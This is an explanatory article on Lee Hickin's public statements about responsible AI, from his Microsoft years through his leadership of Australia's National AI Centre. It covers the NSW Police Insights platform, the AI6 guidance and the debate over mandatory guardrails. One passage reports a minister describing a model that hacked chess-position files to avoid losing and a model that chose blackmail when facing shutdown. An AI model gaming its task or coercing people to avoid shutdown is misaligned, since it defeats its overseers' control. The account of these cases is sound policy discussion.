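# Lee Hickin's talks and interviews on responsible AI, from Microsoft to Australia's National AI Centre

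## Who is Lee Hickin, and where has he spoken about AI?

Lee Hickin is a technology executive who in 2025 became head of Australia's National AI Centre (NAIC), the government body that helps Australian organisations adopt artificial intelligence and use it safely. He joined from Microsoft, where he had been chief technology officer for Australia and later led AI policy for Asia. At both organisations he has given talks and interviews about responsible AI, how much governance a particular use of AI needs, and what Australia stands to gain from the technology. Because he spoke first for a company that sells AI and then for a government that was deciding how far to regulate it, his public statements offer some evidence of whether a person's emphasis changes with his employer.

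### Career

Hickin studied business and information technology at Bournemouth University in England. His jobs before Microsoft included software engineering at Tivoli and IBM and security architecture at RSA Security, according to the National AI Centre. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, he worked at Microsoft from 2005 to 2015, first on security technology and then on products for the Internet of Things, the network of machines and sensors that send data without a person entering it. He then spent two years at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. He returned to Microsoft in 2018 as chief technology officer and became its AI technology and policy lead for Asia in 2023.

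Hickin's second period at Microsoft matters most here because he both encouraged customers to adopt AI and headed the Australian and New Zealand arm of the company's Office of Responsible AI. According to Information Age, the office audits Microsoft's machine-learning projects.

He advised governments during the same years. He was a founding member of the NSW AI Review Committee, the expert panel that reviews the New South Wales government's AI projects, and served on it for four years. (Official biographies call it the AI Assurance Committee, and the minister who appointed him to the NAIC called it the AI Advisory Committee.) He was also on the board of AI Verify, Singapore's programme for testing AI systems against governance principles. According to The Hatchery, an events company, he was also on the committee for the federal government's AI Action Plan.

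Published accounts disagree about how long Hickin worked at Microsoft. Place (2026), a journalist who interviewed him for the not-for-profit governance publisher Community Directors, called him a "veteran of 35 years at Microsoft". iTnews, in *"Reshaped" National AI Centre to be run by ex-Microsoft Australia CTO*, counted 18 years over two stints. The lower figure fits the known dates, which give stints of about ten and seven years. In *A new front door for AI in Australia* (2026), Hickin wrote of more than 30 years in the IT industry, so Place probably counted his whole career as time at Microsoft.

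Ed Husic, then the industry and science minister, announced Hickin's NAIC appointment on LinkedIn in mid-March 2025. Startup Daily's *Artificial intelligence expert Lee Hickin departs Microsoft to become National AI Centre* (2025) quotes Husic calling Hickin "an ideal fit for the centre" because of his commercial experience and his work on government AI policy. Place dates the appointment to the middle of that year, which is too late for the announcement but may be when Hickin settled into the job.

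Hickin was still executive director of the National AI Centre on 20 August 2026, when he signed *Partnering to do Good Things with AI* in that role (Hickin, 2026). The centre's undated "About" page also lists him as executive director. Neither page shows whether he still held the post in December.

### The National AI Centre

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, set up the NAIC in 2021. Its first director, Stela Solar, had also worked at Microsoft. The Australian Senate (2024) lists her as a witness for a CSIRO body at its inquiry into AI in May 2024. She left the director's post that year.

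The 2024 federal budget provided A$21.6 million over four years to "reshape" the centre under the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, iTnews reported. That averages A$5.4 million a year. By comparison, Husic's successor as industry minister, Tim Ayres, told senators in 2026 that CSIRO receives around a billion dollars a year. The centre was small when Hickin took over, and its parent organisation and leader had both recently changed.

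The centre states that it is part of the department, although Place describes the reshaped centre as a standalone government entity. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Proof Committee Hansard* (2026) supports the centre's account. It lists Hickin and his deputy, Brett Szmajda, under the department's science and technology program, and lists CSIRO separately. This affects how to read Hickin's comments on government policy, because he is an official in the department that helps to make it and may be less free to criticise it than the head of an independent body.

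The National AI Centre publishes tools, templates and worked examples for organisations that want to use AI, puts businesses in touch with Australian suppliers, and supports a network of "AI adopt centres" for small firms. It has also run a competition for startups. More than 190 applied to the first one in 2024, and the winner, an Australian National University spin-out called Dragonfly Thinking, received about A$300,000 in support, according to Startup Daily. The centre says it helps deliver the National AI Plan, in which the government undertakes to capture the economic opportunity of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. Legislation and regulation fall under the third goal, but the centre's own list of tasks doesn't include enforcing rules.

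When Hickin joined the NAIC, there was a dispute over whether AI guardrails should be voluntary or legally binding. In 2024 the government had issued the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which set out ten optional guardrails for organisations that develop or deploy AI. The same year, it proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses, which would be legally binding. Information Age reported that Hickin's job would include helping industry put the voluntary standard into practice while technology vendors lobbied against the binding version. Startup Daily reported that, while at Microsoft, he had worked with the NAIC to help formulate an AI safety standard. He declined to comment when Information Age asked whether he supported the government's proposal for binding rules.

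Since then, the centre has condensed the ten guardrails into six practices, known as the AI6. In May 2026, it launched a website, ai.gov.au.

### What "responsible AI" means

Responsible AI means building and using AI under stated principles, such as fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and accountability, with processes to check that people follow them. Setting up these processes is harder than publishing a list of principles, because a company has to decide who examines a system, what they look for and what happens when they find a problem.

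A case from Hickin's own career shows how the parts work in practice. The New South Wales police adopted Insights, a platform that uses Microsoft's AI technology to speed up the analysis of evidence. Fairness is the principle most obviously at stake. The NSW AI Review Committee reviewed the platform and warned that it could bias investigations against communities that appear more often in the surveillance material fed into it. If cameras cover one neighbourhood more heavily than another, a tool that searches the footage will find more of that neighbourhood's residents, even if it makes no mistakes and crime is equally common in both places.

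Legal academics raised a different concern, about the platform's biometric models, which identify people by physical features such as the face. These models are more likely to misidentify members of minorities. This unfairness comes from errors in the model rather than uneven data, so better accuracy would reduce it but would not address the committee's concern.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI had carried out its own audits of the platform's risks, but Hickin refused to release or summarise them, according to Information Age. Responsible AI calls for transparency as well as such checks, and outsiders could not judge how well Microsoft had done them. The episode is also the clearest case on record of Hickin's two roles overlapping in one project. The magazine pointed out that he sat on the committee while working for the supplier, but did not report whether he took part in the committee's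 review of Insights.

### Where he has spoken

Some of Hickin's public appearances have a recording or a text in his own words, but others have only a host's summary or a biography on a conference website.

Hickin's best-documented appearance from his Microsoft years was on 16 August 2024, when he gave evidence to the Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence. The Australian Senate lists him as one of four Microsoft witnesses. The hearing was recorded, and Microsoft's testimony begins just over five hours in, according to *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, a press release from the campaign group Australians for AI Safety. The release also quotes Hickin directly on the value of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced AI. However, the group was campaigning for such an institute and picked the passages that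 supported it. Microsoft later sent the committee written answers to further questions, but these are the company's answers and don't show Hickin's own wording.

He returned to the Senate on 2 June 2026 as a government official, for a hearing on the federal budget. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee lists him as attending, but that alone does not show that he spoke. The chair said in opening the hearing that senators may not ask departmental officers for opinions on matters of policy, though they may ask for explanations of policies and for facts about how the government adopted them. This rule does not apply to company witnesses. If Hickin has said less about the merits of regulation since 2025, that may be partly because of his government role rather than a change of mind.

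His own writing is the safest source for his views, including the May and August 2026 posts on ai.gov.au already mentioned. *Responsible AI at Microsoft* (Hickin, 2024) is a slide deck from his time at Microsoft, prepared for the World Congress on Computational Intelligence, an academic conference. Slides preserve the order of an argument and its evidence, but not what the speaker said.

Two interviews from 2026 quote him at length. *Neural Notes* (2026), SmartCompany's weekly column on AI in Australia, reports a conversation with him at the launch of a robotics and AI accelerator in Brisbane. Place spoke to him after a Melbourne conference on technology for social justice, run by the not-for-profit Infoxchange. Hickin attended that conference, but the interview is not evidence that he gave a talk there. Information Age quotes only one sentence from him at a 2024 roundtable hosted by the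 Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation.

Podcasts are harder to use without the audio. The published notes for The AI Grapple, presented by Kate vanderVoort of the AI Success Lab, list themes from governance to data centres in the host's words. A heading such as "Why most AI failures are human, not technical" records a topic of the conversation, not a quotation from Hickin.

The speaker listings are the weakest sources. Hickin's profile appears on the sites of Terrapinn (which organises the Tech in Gov conference), the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), IPAA ACT (the Canberra branch of the public administration institute) and Integrate (an audiovisual trade show). All four carry nearly the same undated biography, and none describes a session. The biography credits him with a "clear focus" on balancing safety mechanisms against confidence in AI, but it is promotional text and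 its four appearances should not be counted as separate statements of his position. The Australian National University records him as a visitor to its School of Cybernetics in 2023 but does not report what he said.

The table puts the dated appearances first. "Listing only" marks those for which a profile or an attendance record is the sole trace.

| Date | Event or outlet | Role at the time | Subject | What survives |
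|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Visit to the School of Cybernetics, Canberra | Chief technology officer, Microsoft Australia | Artificial intelligence | Listing only, from the Australian National University |
| 2024 | Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation roundtable | AI policy lead, Microsoft Asia | Guardrails for AI | One sentence quoted by Information Age |
| June 2024 | World Congress on Computational Intelligence | AI policy lead, Microsoft Asia | Responsible AI at Microsoft | Slides by Hickin |
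| 16 August 2024 | Senate inquiry into adopting AI, Canberra | AI policy lead, Microsoft Asia | AI policy, including safety institutes | Recording; quotations chosen by Australians for AI Safety |
| March 2025 | LinkedIn post | Incoming director, NAIC | His appointment | Quotations in iTnews and Startup Daily |
| 24 March 2026 | Neural Notes column | Executive director, NAIC | Australia's advantage in AI | Quotations in SmartCompany |
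| 7 May 2026 | Post on ai.gov.au | Executive director, NAIC | Launch of the website | Text by Hickin |
| 27 May 2026 | Community Directors interview | Executive director, NAIC | AI in not-for-profits; risk and opportunity | Quotations in Place |
| 2 June 2026 | Senate budget estimates, Canberra | Executive director, NAIC | Industry and science budget | Listing only, from the Senate Economics Legislation Committee |
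| 20 August 2026 | Post on ai.gov.au | Executive director, NAIC | AI skills and digital exclusion | Text by Hickin |
| Undated | Comment on the police platform Insights | Microsoft; member of the NSW AI Review Committee | AI in policing | Short quotations in Information Age |
| Undated | Hatchery event | AI policy lead, Microsoft Asia | Not stated | Listing only, from The Hatchery |
| Undated | AI podcast | Executive director, NAIC | Adoption, governance and sovereignty | Host's summary from The AI Grapple |
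| Undated | Tech in Gov | Executive director, NAIC | Not stated | Listing only, from Terrapinn |
| Undated | Company directors' institute | Executive director, NAIC | Not stated | Listing only, from the AICD |
| Undated | Public administration institute | Executive director, NAIC | Not stated | Listing only, from IPAA ACT |
| Undated | Audiovisual trade show | Executive director, NAIC | Not stated | Listing only, from Integrate |

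## What did he say about responsible AI at Microsoft?

At Microsoft, Hickin argued that nobody would get much value from AI unless people trusted it. He promoted the company's technology to Australian organisations while helping to run the internal system meant to make it trustworthy.

### Microsoft's internal checks

Jasmine Begum, a Microsoft director for South-East Asia, outlined the history of that system in *Balancing AI Opportunities with Responsible Governance in the APAC region* (2023). The company adopted AI principles in 2018, and her slides list six: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. In 2019 it set up the Office of Responsible AI and issued the first version of its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook that it revised in 2022. The standard breaks the principles into goals, which are the outcomes a team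 must achieve, and the goals into requirements, which are the steps the team must take to achieve them.

By May 2020, Hickin chaired Microsoft's Australian Responsible AI Ethics Committee, according to *Trust & collaboration in a digital world* (2020), an interview published by RMIT, a university in Melbourne. RMIT described the committee's job as helping customers and governments with the ethical problems that AI raises. He later led the Asia region for Microsoft's global Responsible AI team, according to a biography published by IPAA ACT, the Canberra branch of the Institute of Public Administration Australia.

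### Early interviews

Hickin was Microsoft Australia's national technology officer when he appeared on the AI in Education podcast. The episode is undated, but it can't be older than September 2019, when the podcast began. The only written record is the hosts' summary in the notes to *AI in Australia with guest Lee Hickin, Microsoft Australia NTO*. He talked about a project to count fish in Darwin Harbour and another in Kakadu National Park. Microsoft's *AI transforms Kakadu management* explains that rangers, the science agency CSIRO and Microsoft combined AI with Indigenous knowledge in Kakadu to care for animals and their habitats. The hosts concluded that Hickin attributed the success of such projects to a blend of technology and good professional judgement.

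These are fairly easy cases for that view, because a ranger who doubts the software's results can check them against their own knowledge of the place, and no one loses a job or a court case if the software miscounts fish.

The hosts spent nearly half the episode on responsible AI, including why, in their words, an organisation can't "do nothing until the dust has settled". The notes don't include Hickin's reasons, but the usual argument is that people learn to use a technology well by using it, so an organisation that waits for settled rules won't have the experience to apply them. This argument is strongest where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, and weaker where one organisation experiments and other people are harmed by its errors.

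The RMIT interview came out of a webinar on the future of work and quotes Hickin at length. When asked what steps would build trust in AI and autonomous systems, he compared AI to the wheel and the spear, and said earlier industrial leaps may have "taken away five opportunities but created 15 more". His answer dealt more with fear of the technology than with why someone might distrust a particular system. He didn't mention testing, audits or a way for people to complain, although he chaired an ethics committee at the time.

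He gave no source for the figures of five and 15, which were probably illustrative. Even if the ratio were right, it would not show whether the people who lose the five opportunities would get the 15, or how long they would have to wait.

Hickin also told RMIT that autonomous systems would replace "our need to be there to do things", then said their value was "to augment, but not to replace". These remarks are consistent if he meant that machines should take over tasks while people keep their jobs, but he didn't explain how an employer would be held to that. He thought adaptability and curiosity would keep people valuable, and gave the example of a small child who learns to recognise cats from a few pictures when a machine needs thousands. That was a fair description of most image classifiers in 2020, but later models can often learn a new category from a handful of examples, so the comparison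 is now a weaker basis for career advice.

Hickin was more specific about Covid-19, saying he was doing a lot of work to keep trust "front and centre" in governments' responses. People had concerns about the data and the systems that analysed it, and he wanted to know how Indigenous, remote and city communities were using the technology and whether it compromised their basic expectations of privacy. He did not name a system or say what protections he had recommended, but he had recognised that the same technology can affect communities differently, which became the central issue in the police case a year later.

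A third interview, *AI with Responsibility* on the Global AI Podcast, is undated but comes from his time as chief technology officer. The blurb includes the question of whether chief executives champion ethics in their organisations or leave it to the data scientists, but not his answer.

### Generative AI and the case for rules

After Hickin moved to the Asian policy job in 2023, he spoke more about governance. In January 2024 he discussed Microsoft's work with Asian governments in an interview on BFM 89.9, a Malaysian business radio station, but *Shaping AI's Future* (2024) contains only a summary of the programme. Information Age reported that at the Malaysian roundtable that year, he said AI "needs guardrails to protect society" and also flexibility to deal with global problems. Supporters and opponents of binding rules could both agree with that, because he didn't say who should set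 the guardrails or what should happen to a company that ignored them.

His June 2024 slides for the World Congress on Computational Intelligence are much more detailed. Hickin opened with a 2023 survey by the University of Queensland and KPMG, in which 73% of people were concerned about the potential risks of AI and 75% said assurance mechanisms would make them more willing to trust it. The survey supports his claim that checks can win trust, but it can't show that they make AI safer, since a weak check would also increase trust if people believed in it.

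He then set out how Microsoft builds generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, using four functions from a risk framework by the US standards agency NIST:

- **Govern:** assign roles and document the process.
- **Map:** look for risks through impact assessments, privacy and security reviews, and red teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its faults.
- **Measure:** test how common the risks are and how well the remedies work.
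- **Manage:** reduce the risks through human review, openness with users and continued monitoring.

Another slide shows the protections around a model in use. The application adds instructions and reference material to the user's request. A filter screens the combined prompt before it reaches the model, then screens the model's answer before the user sees it.

These engineering measures address two well-known problems, because reference material makes false answers less likely and the filter makes misuse harder. The slides do not mention copyright or deepfakes, and little else that Hickin said about specific risks of generative AI between 2023 and early 2025 survives in print. He may have said more on the AI in Education podcast, which he joined as a co-host. Podknife's *AI Education Podcast* lists 69 episodes averaging 36 minutes. The hosts told listeners that they were "not describing the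 official Microsoft position on anything", so the recordings may be a better guide to his own opinions than a company slide deck. Begum had used the same organisation chart a year earlier, which suggests that parts of Hickin's deck were standard Microsoft material.

The last part of the deck covers international rules and goes further than the remark in Malaysia. Its "proposed next steps" include requiring developers to notify governments when they are building a highly capable model, and licensing the companies that supply the computing power. Safety standards would come from a network of AI safety institutes, which are public testing bodies. He also discussed their value at the Senate inquiry two months later. Microsoft is a large supplier of computing power, so it would need one of the proposed licences, though a big company can usually meet licence conditions more easily than a small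 rival can.

So when Hickin presented Microsoft's case in 2024, the company did not oppose every binding rule. But these proposals concerned the most powerful models and the data centres behind them. Australia's mandatory guardrails were mainly about high-risk uses, such as decisions that affect someone's legal rights, and the slides do not show whether he supported binding rules for those uses.

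Hickin's slides list three criteria for an internal "sensitive uses" review at Microsoft: a consequential effect on a person's legal rights or life opportunities, a risk of physical or psychological injury, and a threat to human rights. A Microsoft official told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that when a system meets any of these criteria, a governance team decides whether the company can go ahead. Software that helps police find suspects would seem to meet at least the first and third.

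### The NSW Police Insights platform

The New South Wales police force added Microsoft's AI services, which went fully live in February 2021, to Insights, its own investigation platform. The police were collecting about a terabyte of video a day from street cameras, body-worn cameras and dashcams, according to iTnews' *NSW Police runs AI over evidence using Microsoft Azure*. The software searched the footage for vehicles, locations and objects such as a backpack or a tie. It also transcribed interviews, and detectives could plot a person's movements on a map.

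The police and their supplier said the platform saved a lot of time. According to Microsoft's *NSW Police steals a march on criminal activity*, the platform took in 14,000 pieces of CCTV in about five hours in one murder and assault investigation, and detectives pieced together the sequence of events within days instead of the months they would previously have needed. Gordon Dunsford, the force's technology chief, said officers were spending less than half as long on CCTV as before. These figures don't show how often the platform led officers to the wrong person.

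In Microsoft's announcement of the project, Hickin called it "a privilege to work alongside NSW Police", said the platform was "accelerating justice", and described it as a clear example of AI used "for the good of the entire community". He probably made these comments in the middle of 2021. The announcement has no date, but iTnews covered it some time after April 2021, while the police were still waiting to move Insights to Microsoft's cloud. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *The Brave New and Inaccurate World of Artificial Intelligence Policing* dates that move to June.

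The NSW AI Review Committee, of which Hickin was a founding member, discussed Insights that November, when its AI services had been running for nine months. According to Sydney Criminal Lawyers, the committee feared that the platform would wrongly flag people as suspects because they spent time in high-crime areas. The police said they had tested the AI extensively to avoid bias, but software that recognises every backpack correctly can still lead police to suspect people who happen to be nearby.

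Hickin's praise seems to have come some months before the committee's discussion, so it doesn't show that he dismissed a warning he had already heard. But he was confident that the platform would benefit the "entire community" before the state's expert panel had finished examining who might be harmed.

Accounts of the committee's conclusion differ in strength. The committee said the tool "could bias crime investigations and prevention efforts", according to The Saturday Paper's *NSW Police Force's use of AI raised watchdog concerns*. In *Transparency is not a luxury in police AI*, a post for the campaign group Digital Rights Watch, Thorpe (2026) wrote that the committee had found the system "neither fair nor accurate". The Saturday Paper's wording is safer because its report drew on documents sought under freedom of information law, while Thorpe was writing a year later to argue for stricter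 oversight. The committee does not publish its reports, and the newspaper's story appeared on 1 February 2025, more than three years after the committee met.

The legal academics whom Information Age cited were worried about biometric models in Insights, but Microsoft said its part of the system recognised objects and did not use facial recognition. Sydney Criminal Lawyers agrees, and attributes the racial errors to Cognitec, a separate product that the police used to match faces. Cognitec misidentified West African people almost seven times as often as white people, but that figure does not apply to Insights. Dunsford hoped that AI might one day identify a person by gait, which would be a biometric use.

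Microsoft said in its announcement that ethics had been "front and centre". It also said that its Office of Responsible AI reviews "many" AI products for their effect on human rights, but did not explicitly say that the office had reviewed this one. Information Age reported that it had, but gave no reason for Hickin's refusal to release or summarise the audits. Microsoft may have had good reasons to withhold a full audit of a police system, such as security or customer confidentiality. It would have had much less reason to withhold a short summary of the risks it had found and the changes it had made, and publishing one would have served transparency, one of Microsoft's stated principles.

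Neither Information Age nor Sydney Criminal Lawyers reports whether Hickin attended the November meeting, declared his employer's interest or stepped aside. Information Age did not accuse him of breaking any rule. It presented his two roles as an example of how hard it is to balance innovation against risk, and called him a "safe pick" for the National AI Centre. Jeremy Nadel wrote both the Information Age article and the Saturday Paper's report, so they are not independent accounts.

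The committee could not have stopped the project anyway, at least under its present rules. Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* explains that the committee's guidance is advisory and that agencies keep full authority over their decisions. Neither Sydney Criminal Lawyers nor Information Age includes a reply from the police or Microsoft to its concern about location. The closest thing to a reply is about Cognitec. In February 2024 David Hudson, a deputy police commissioner, told a parliamentary hearing that officers never charge anyone on a face match alone. Hudson was relying on human judgement to catch the software's mistakes, much as Hickin had in the Kakadu example, but a check before charging comes too late for an innocent person the police have already investigated.

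## What does he say about AI risk and governance at the National AI Centre?

As head of the National AI Centre, Hickin argues that organisations should manage the risks of AI in proportion to how they use it, and that many have more to lose by avoiding it than by using it. He made this argument most fully in his May 2026 interview with Community Directors.

### The argument of the interview

Hickin told Place that he took the job because Australia was neglecting a big opportunity. In his view, the centre had been "focused on risks and rules, but wasn't focused on opportunity and potential". He wanted to "rebalance that conversation" by keeping the risks in proportion and showing people what they would gain by managing them.

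Hickin uses the term "proportionality" to mean matching the effort spent on governing AI to the risk of the use and the size of the organisation. His example was a farmer who uses AI to work out how much feed and water the farm needs and to roster backpackers for the season. He said the farmer does not run "an existential risk of causing harm to people", and that a leak of the farm's data would not endanger national security.

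The example works well for feed and water, because the farmer suffers most from a bad estimate and will soon notice it. The roster is a less obvious case, because backpackers are often far from home and depend on the farm for their hours. If the software shared out shifts unfairly, it would harm people who would find it hard to complain. The farmer would still need only a light check, such as reading the roster before sending it out.

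Hickin also described bias and harm to disadvantaged communities as "probably more real" than the risk of AI wiping out humanity. He grouped with them the worry that AI might dismiss a culture or flatten it through "Americanisation". Place wrote that Hickin thinks the risks can be "overblown", but that is the reporter's word, and Hickin's quoted remarks are milder.

Hickin concluded that for not-for-profits "there's probably a bigger risk in not embracing the opportunity". He said their staff worry less about losing their jobs than about "letting somebody down or leaving somebody behind". He gave no figures, and whether he is right must depend on the task. If a charity uses AI to draft grant applications, a mistake does little harm and staff can spend the time saved on clients. If it uses AI to decide which family gets emergency housing, a mistake harms a family that had no say in the choice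 of software. Hickin added the condition that organisations, and not-for-profits especially, should be open about where and how they use AI.

### From ten guardrails to the AI6

Place credits Hickin with introducing the AI6, the six practices that replaced the ten guardrails of the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. He launched them, but according to the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), the Centre's staff started on the new version in late 2024, several months before his appointment.

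They had good reason to simplify. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails*, an organisation had to adopt all ten guardrails to adopt the 2024 standard fully. Most of the industry representatives the centre consulted wanted shorter advice that was easier to act on, particularly for small and medium-sized firms. In a survey published in August 2025, 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29% had put the relevant practices in place. Confidence had fallen among organisations with 20 to 99 employees.

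The centre published the six practices in October 2025 in two versions. The ten-page Foundations is for organisations that are new to AI or use it in low-risk ways. The much longer implementation guidance is for those with high-risk uses, and also covers companies that develop AI.

In a video that accompanies the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Supporting safer AI adoption*, Hickin said that "earning trust through responsible use is essential" for businesses that want the benefits of AI. He made a similar case at Microsoft. He emphasises responsibility more in the video than in the interview, as one would expect in a launch of safety guidance.

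The table shows where each of the ten guardrails mainly went and what the first steps in Foundations would mean for a small shop that puts a chatbot on its website.

| Practice | Guardrails it absorbed | First steps for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide who is accountable | Accountability | The owner takes charge of AI use and writes a short policy for staff |
| 2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Ways to challenge AI decisions; engagement with the people affected | Work out whom a wrong answer could hurt, and let customers complain to a person |
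| 3. Measure and manage risks | Risk management | Screen the chatbot for risks that need extra attention |
| 4. Share essential information | Telling users about AI; openness along the supply chain; record-keeping | Tell customers that they are talking to software, and enter the chatbot in a register |
| 5. Test and monitor | Data protection and security; testing | Ask the supplier for proof of testing, try out likely questions, keep checking the answers and protect customers' data |
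| 6. Maintain human control | Human oversight | Make sure someone can correct the chatbot or switch it off |

The National AI Centre uses a chatbot to illustrate how risk changes. A chatbot that answers simple questions during business hours, while an employee can monitor it, is low-risk. The risk grows if it runs day and night without supervision and takes on harder questions. The Centre's guidance is voluntary, but Australian consumer law bans misleading statements. If a shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer at midnight that the shop never takes back faulty heaters, the shop may be legally responsible.

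The centre says that the longer version includes every practice from the 2024 standard. Small firms save work by using Foundations, which has 13 actions for getting started and 17 for later. The 2024 standard called for a documented assessment of every AI system, but Foundations leaves the full risk assessment of each use among the later actions. This spares a shop with a harmless tool some paperwork, but a firm that wrongly passes a dangerous use at the first screening may not look at it closely again for some time.

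Foundations also leaves out Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of First Nations peoples to govern how others collect and use their data. The 2024 standard explained that organisations need a community's informed consent before they start an AI project with its data, and that the community must be able to withdraw that consent. The longer version of the new guidance lists the subject among data rights without explaining the need for consent. According to Place, Hickin called data sovereignty for First Nations organisations a key area that still needed to be resolved. That makes the omission odd, especially as a small First Nations business would probably read Foundations first.

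The advice on weighing risks changed too. In 2024 the department warned organisations not to let the potential benefits of AI lead them to overlook its harms. The risk-management advice in the new guidance doesn't repeat that warning, and the National AI Centre now asks organisations to consider "the consequence of not deploying the AI system" alongside each risk. This is similar to Hickin's claim about the risk of not using AI, though nothing shows that he wrote the guidance. The question is sensible, because a hospital that rejects a good diagnostic tool can harm patients, but a manager who already wants the software can easily answer it in favour of deployment.

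### The ai.gov.au website

In his post launching ai.gov.au on 7 May 2026, Hickin wrote that one of the biggest obstacles to AI adoption was "a lack of clarity about the right level of governance". He added that people also struggled to tell which AI capabilities were worth paying for. If he is right, some firms hold back because they don't know how many checks are enough, and proportionate guidance would help them more than encouragement.

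He wanted the site to give Australians the confidence to manage AI's risks and take up its opportunities, and to reduce a mass of conflicting advice to tools people can use. He told Place that Australians had been turning to social media, vendors' websites and intermediaries with something to sell. He saw nothing wrong with those sources but thought the mix was unbalanced.

That is a fair argument for a public website, because a company that sells AI has little reason to tell customers not to use it. But the government isn't neutral either. The National AI Centre describes its focus as "practical uptake" and wants to move organisations from curiosity to use. Readers can expect good advice from it on how to adopt AI safely, but perhaps less on when not to use it.

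One anecdote in the post shows why disclosure matters, although the post does not discuss any specific harm. Hickin recalled trying the voice mode of OpenAI's GPT-4 and "forgetting the fact I was talking to a digital voice", which he found magical and disconcerting. If a technology executive can forget he is talking to a machine he chose to test, a customer who hasn't been told it is a machine is even easier to mislead.

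### Where proportionality works and where it doesn't

Proportionality is central to Hickin's public argument, and he repeats the idea on podcasts, but he did not bring it to Australian policy. In 2024 the government already wanted to make high-risk uses safe while letting low-risk ones "flourish largely unimpeded", according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Introduction to the standard*.

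The principle suits harms that depend on how people use a tool. In Foundations, the centre compares using ChatGPT to draft marketing emails with using the same tool to assess job applications. A clumsy email embarrasses the firm, while a biased screening tool could reject hundreds of qualified people before anyone notices. The employer knows how it is using the tool and can choose its checks accordingly.

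An organisation's size is a poorer guide to how much checking it should do than the risk of its AI use. Small firms have less money for governance, but a small lender that wrongly refuses someone a loan harms that person as much as a big bank would. The centre partly deals with this by directing organisations of any size to the longer guidance if they use AI in high-risk ways.

Proportionality is hardest to apply to dangers that lie in the model itself. In the longer guidance, the centre acknowledges that general-purpose models, and especially frontier models (the most capable at a given time), are "not fully understood, even by their developers", and that they may have abilities nobody has yet discovered. It also accepts that a single organisation in the supply chain may lack full knowledge of the risks. Hickin's farmer can judge whether a feed estimate looks sensible, but cannot find out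 whether an attacker could trick the model into revealing the farm's data. Foundations advises asking the supplier for proof of testing, but a farmer has very little leverage over a company such as OpenAI or Google if that proof is weak.

AI uses that look safe individually can also cause harm together. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech he gave in Sydney in mid-2026, the assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, compared AI agents to drivers who all obey the rules and still end up in gridlock. He said thousands of agents negotiating with one another could cause harm even when no single organisation had done anything wrong or could see the whole system. Assessing one farm's software would not reveal that kind of problem.

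Charlton also gave more weight than Hickin to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. He described a leading model that was losing to a chess engine and hacked the files recording the pieces' positions. In a simulated office, a model chose blackmail in 96% of trials when it learned an executive planned to shut it down. Charlton wanted policymakers to keep everyday harms and frontier risks in view "without letting either one crowd out the other".

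Hickin was speaking to not-for-profits, and "probably more real" is reasonable as a description of the risks they are likely to face. Bias in software already harms people. But a less likely disaster can deserve a lot of attention if preventing it would save enough lives. A farmer can do nothing about the risk of extinction, which is a good reason to leave it out of a farm's AI policy and to make sure someone else is working on it.

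In Australia, part of that job belongs to the new AI Safety Institute, a public body in the same department as Hickin's centre. The institute tests advanced models and advises regulators, and the centre turns its findings into guidance for businesses and the public. The institute's head, Kate Conroy, plans to work on both immediate harms and frontier risks, according to the research centre ADM+S. Splitting the work this way makes Hickin's advice to small users easier to defend, as long as somebody can act on what the institute finds. Charlton said the institute is not a regulator, and the newsletter webcam, in *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, described it as having "no real powers" and a fairly modest budget.

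### The dispute over mandatory guardrails

The government's 2024 proposal would have given some of these protections legal force. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), the first nine voluntary guardrails closely matched the mandatory ones, so a firm that followed the standard would have met most of the mandatory requirements. The tenth voluntary guardrail concerned engaging with the people a system affects. The mandatory proposal also included conformity assessments, in which a company shows that its system meets the rules.

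Supporters of binding rules could cite the government's own consultations, which had found that Australia's regulatory system was not fit to respond to the risks of AI, according to Michael West Media's *Clamps on AI could mire Australia in productivity mud*. The Senate committee that heard Hickin's evidence for Microsoft also favoured binding rules. In its *Final report* (2024), it recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI across the economy, with general-purpose models listed among those uses. The law would then have covered the products that small users can't inspect.

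Opponents feared the rules would slow the economy. The Business Council of Australia wanted the country to follow the United States in avoiding regulation that might hold back productivity, Information Age reported. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, estimated in an interim report that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. It urged the government to pause work on the guardrails and pass AI-specific laws only as "a last resort", according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*. The commission wanted to look for gaps in existing law first.

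In its *HTI submission to Productivity Commission interim report*, the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney sharply criticised the commission, arguing that it had forcefully promoted AI's benefits, even where they were speculative, while doubting harms that Australians were already experiencing. *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia*, an article in The Policymaker, added that waiting for the gap analysis would leave people exposed.

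Much of this dispute is about whether the law should act before or after something goes wrong. A job applicant can already use anti-discrimination law to challenge a biased decision, but only after being rejected, and only if they suspect something was wrong. Mandatory guardrails would have required employers to test hiring software and disclose its use beforehand. New privacy provisions on openness about some automated decisions take effect on 10 December 2026 and should close part of the gap.

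The survey in the centre's guidance gives some support to both supporters and opponents of a legal duty. Far more respondents endorsed ethical AI than practised it, which favours a legal duty because good intentions are evidently not enough. However, the falling confidence of smaller organisations suggests that some would struggle to comply.

Wanting proportionate rules doesn't settle whether they should be binding, because the mandatory guardrails were themselves proportionate. They applied to high-risk settings, so they would have had little effect on Hickin's farmer. Someone could accept everything Hickin told Place and still want binding rules for banks, employers and the police. Hickin has not said publicly whether he favours binding rules. In 2024 he called for both guardrails and flexibility, and he declined to comment on the government's proposal when he was appointed.

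### Government policy since his appointment

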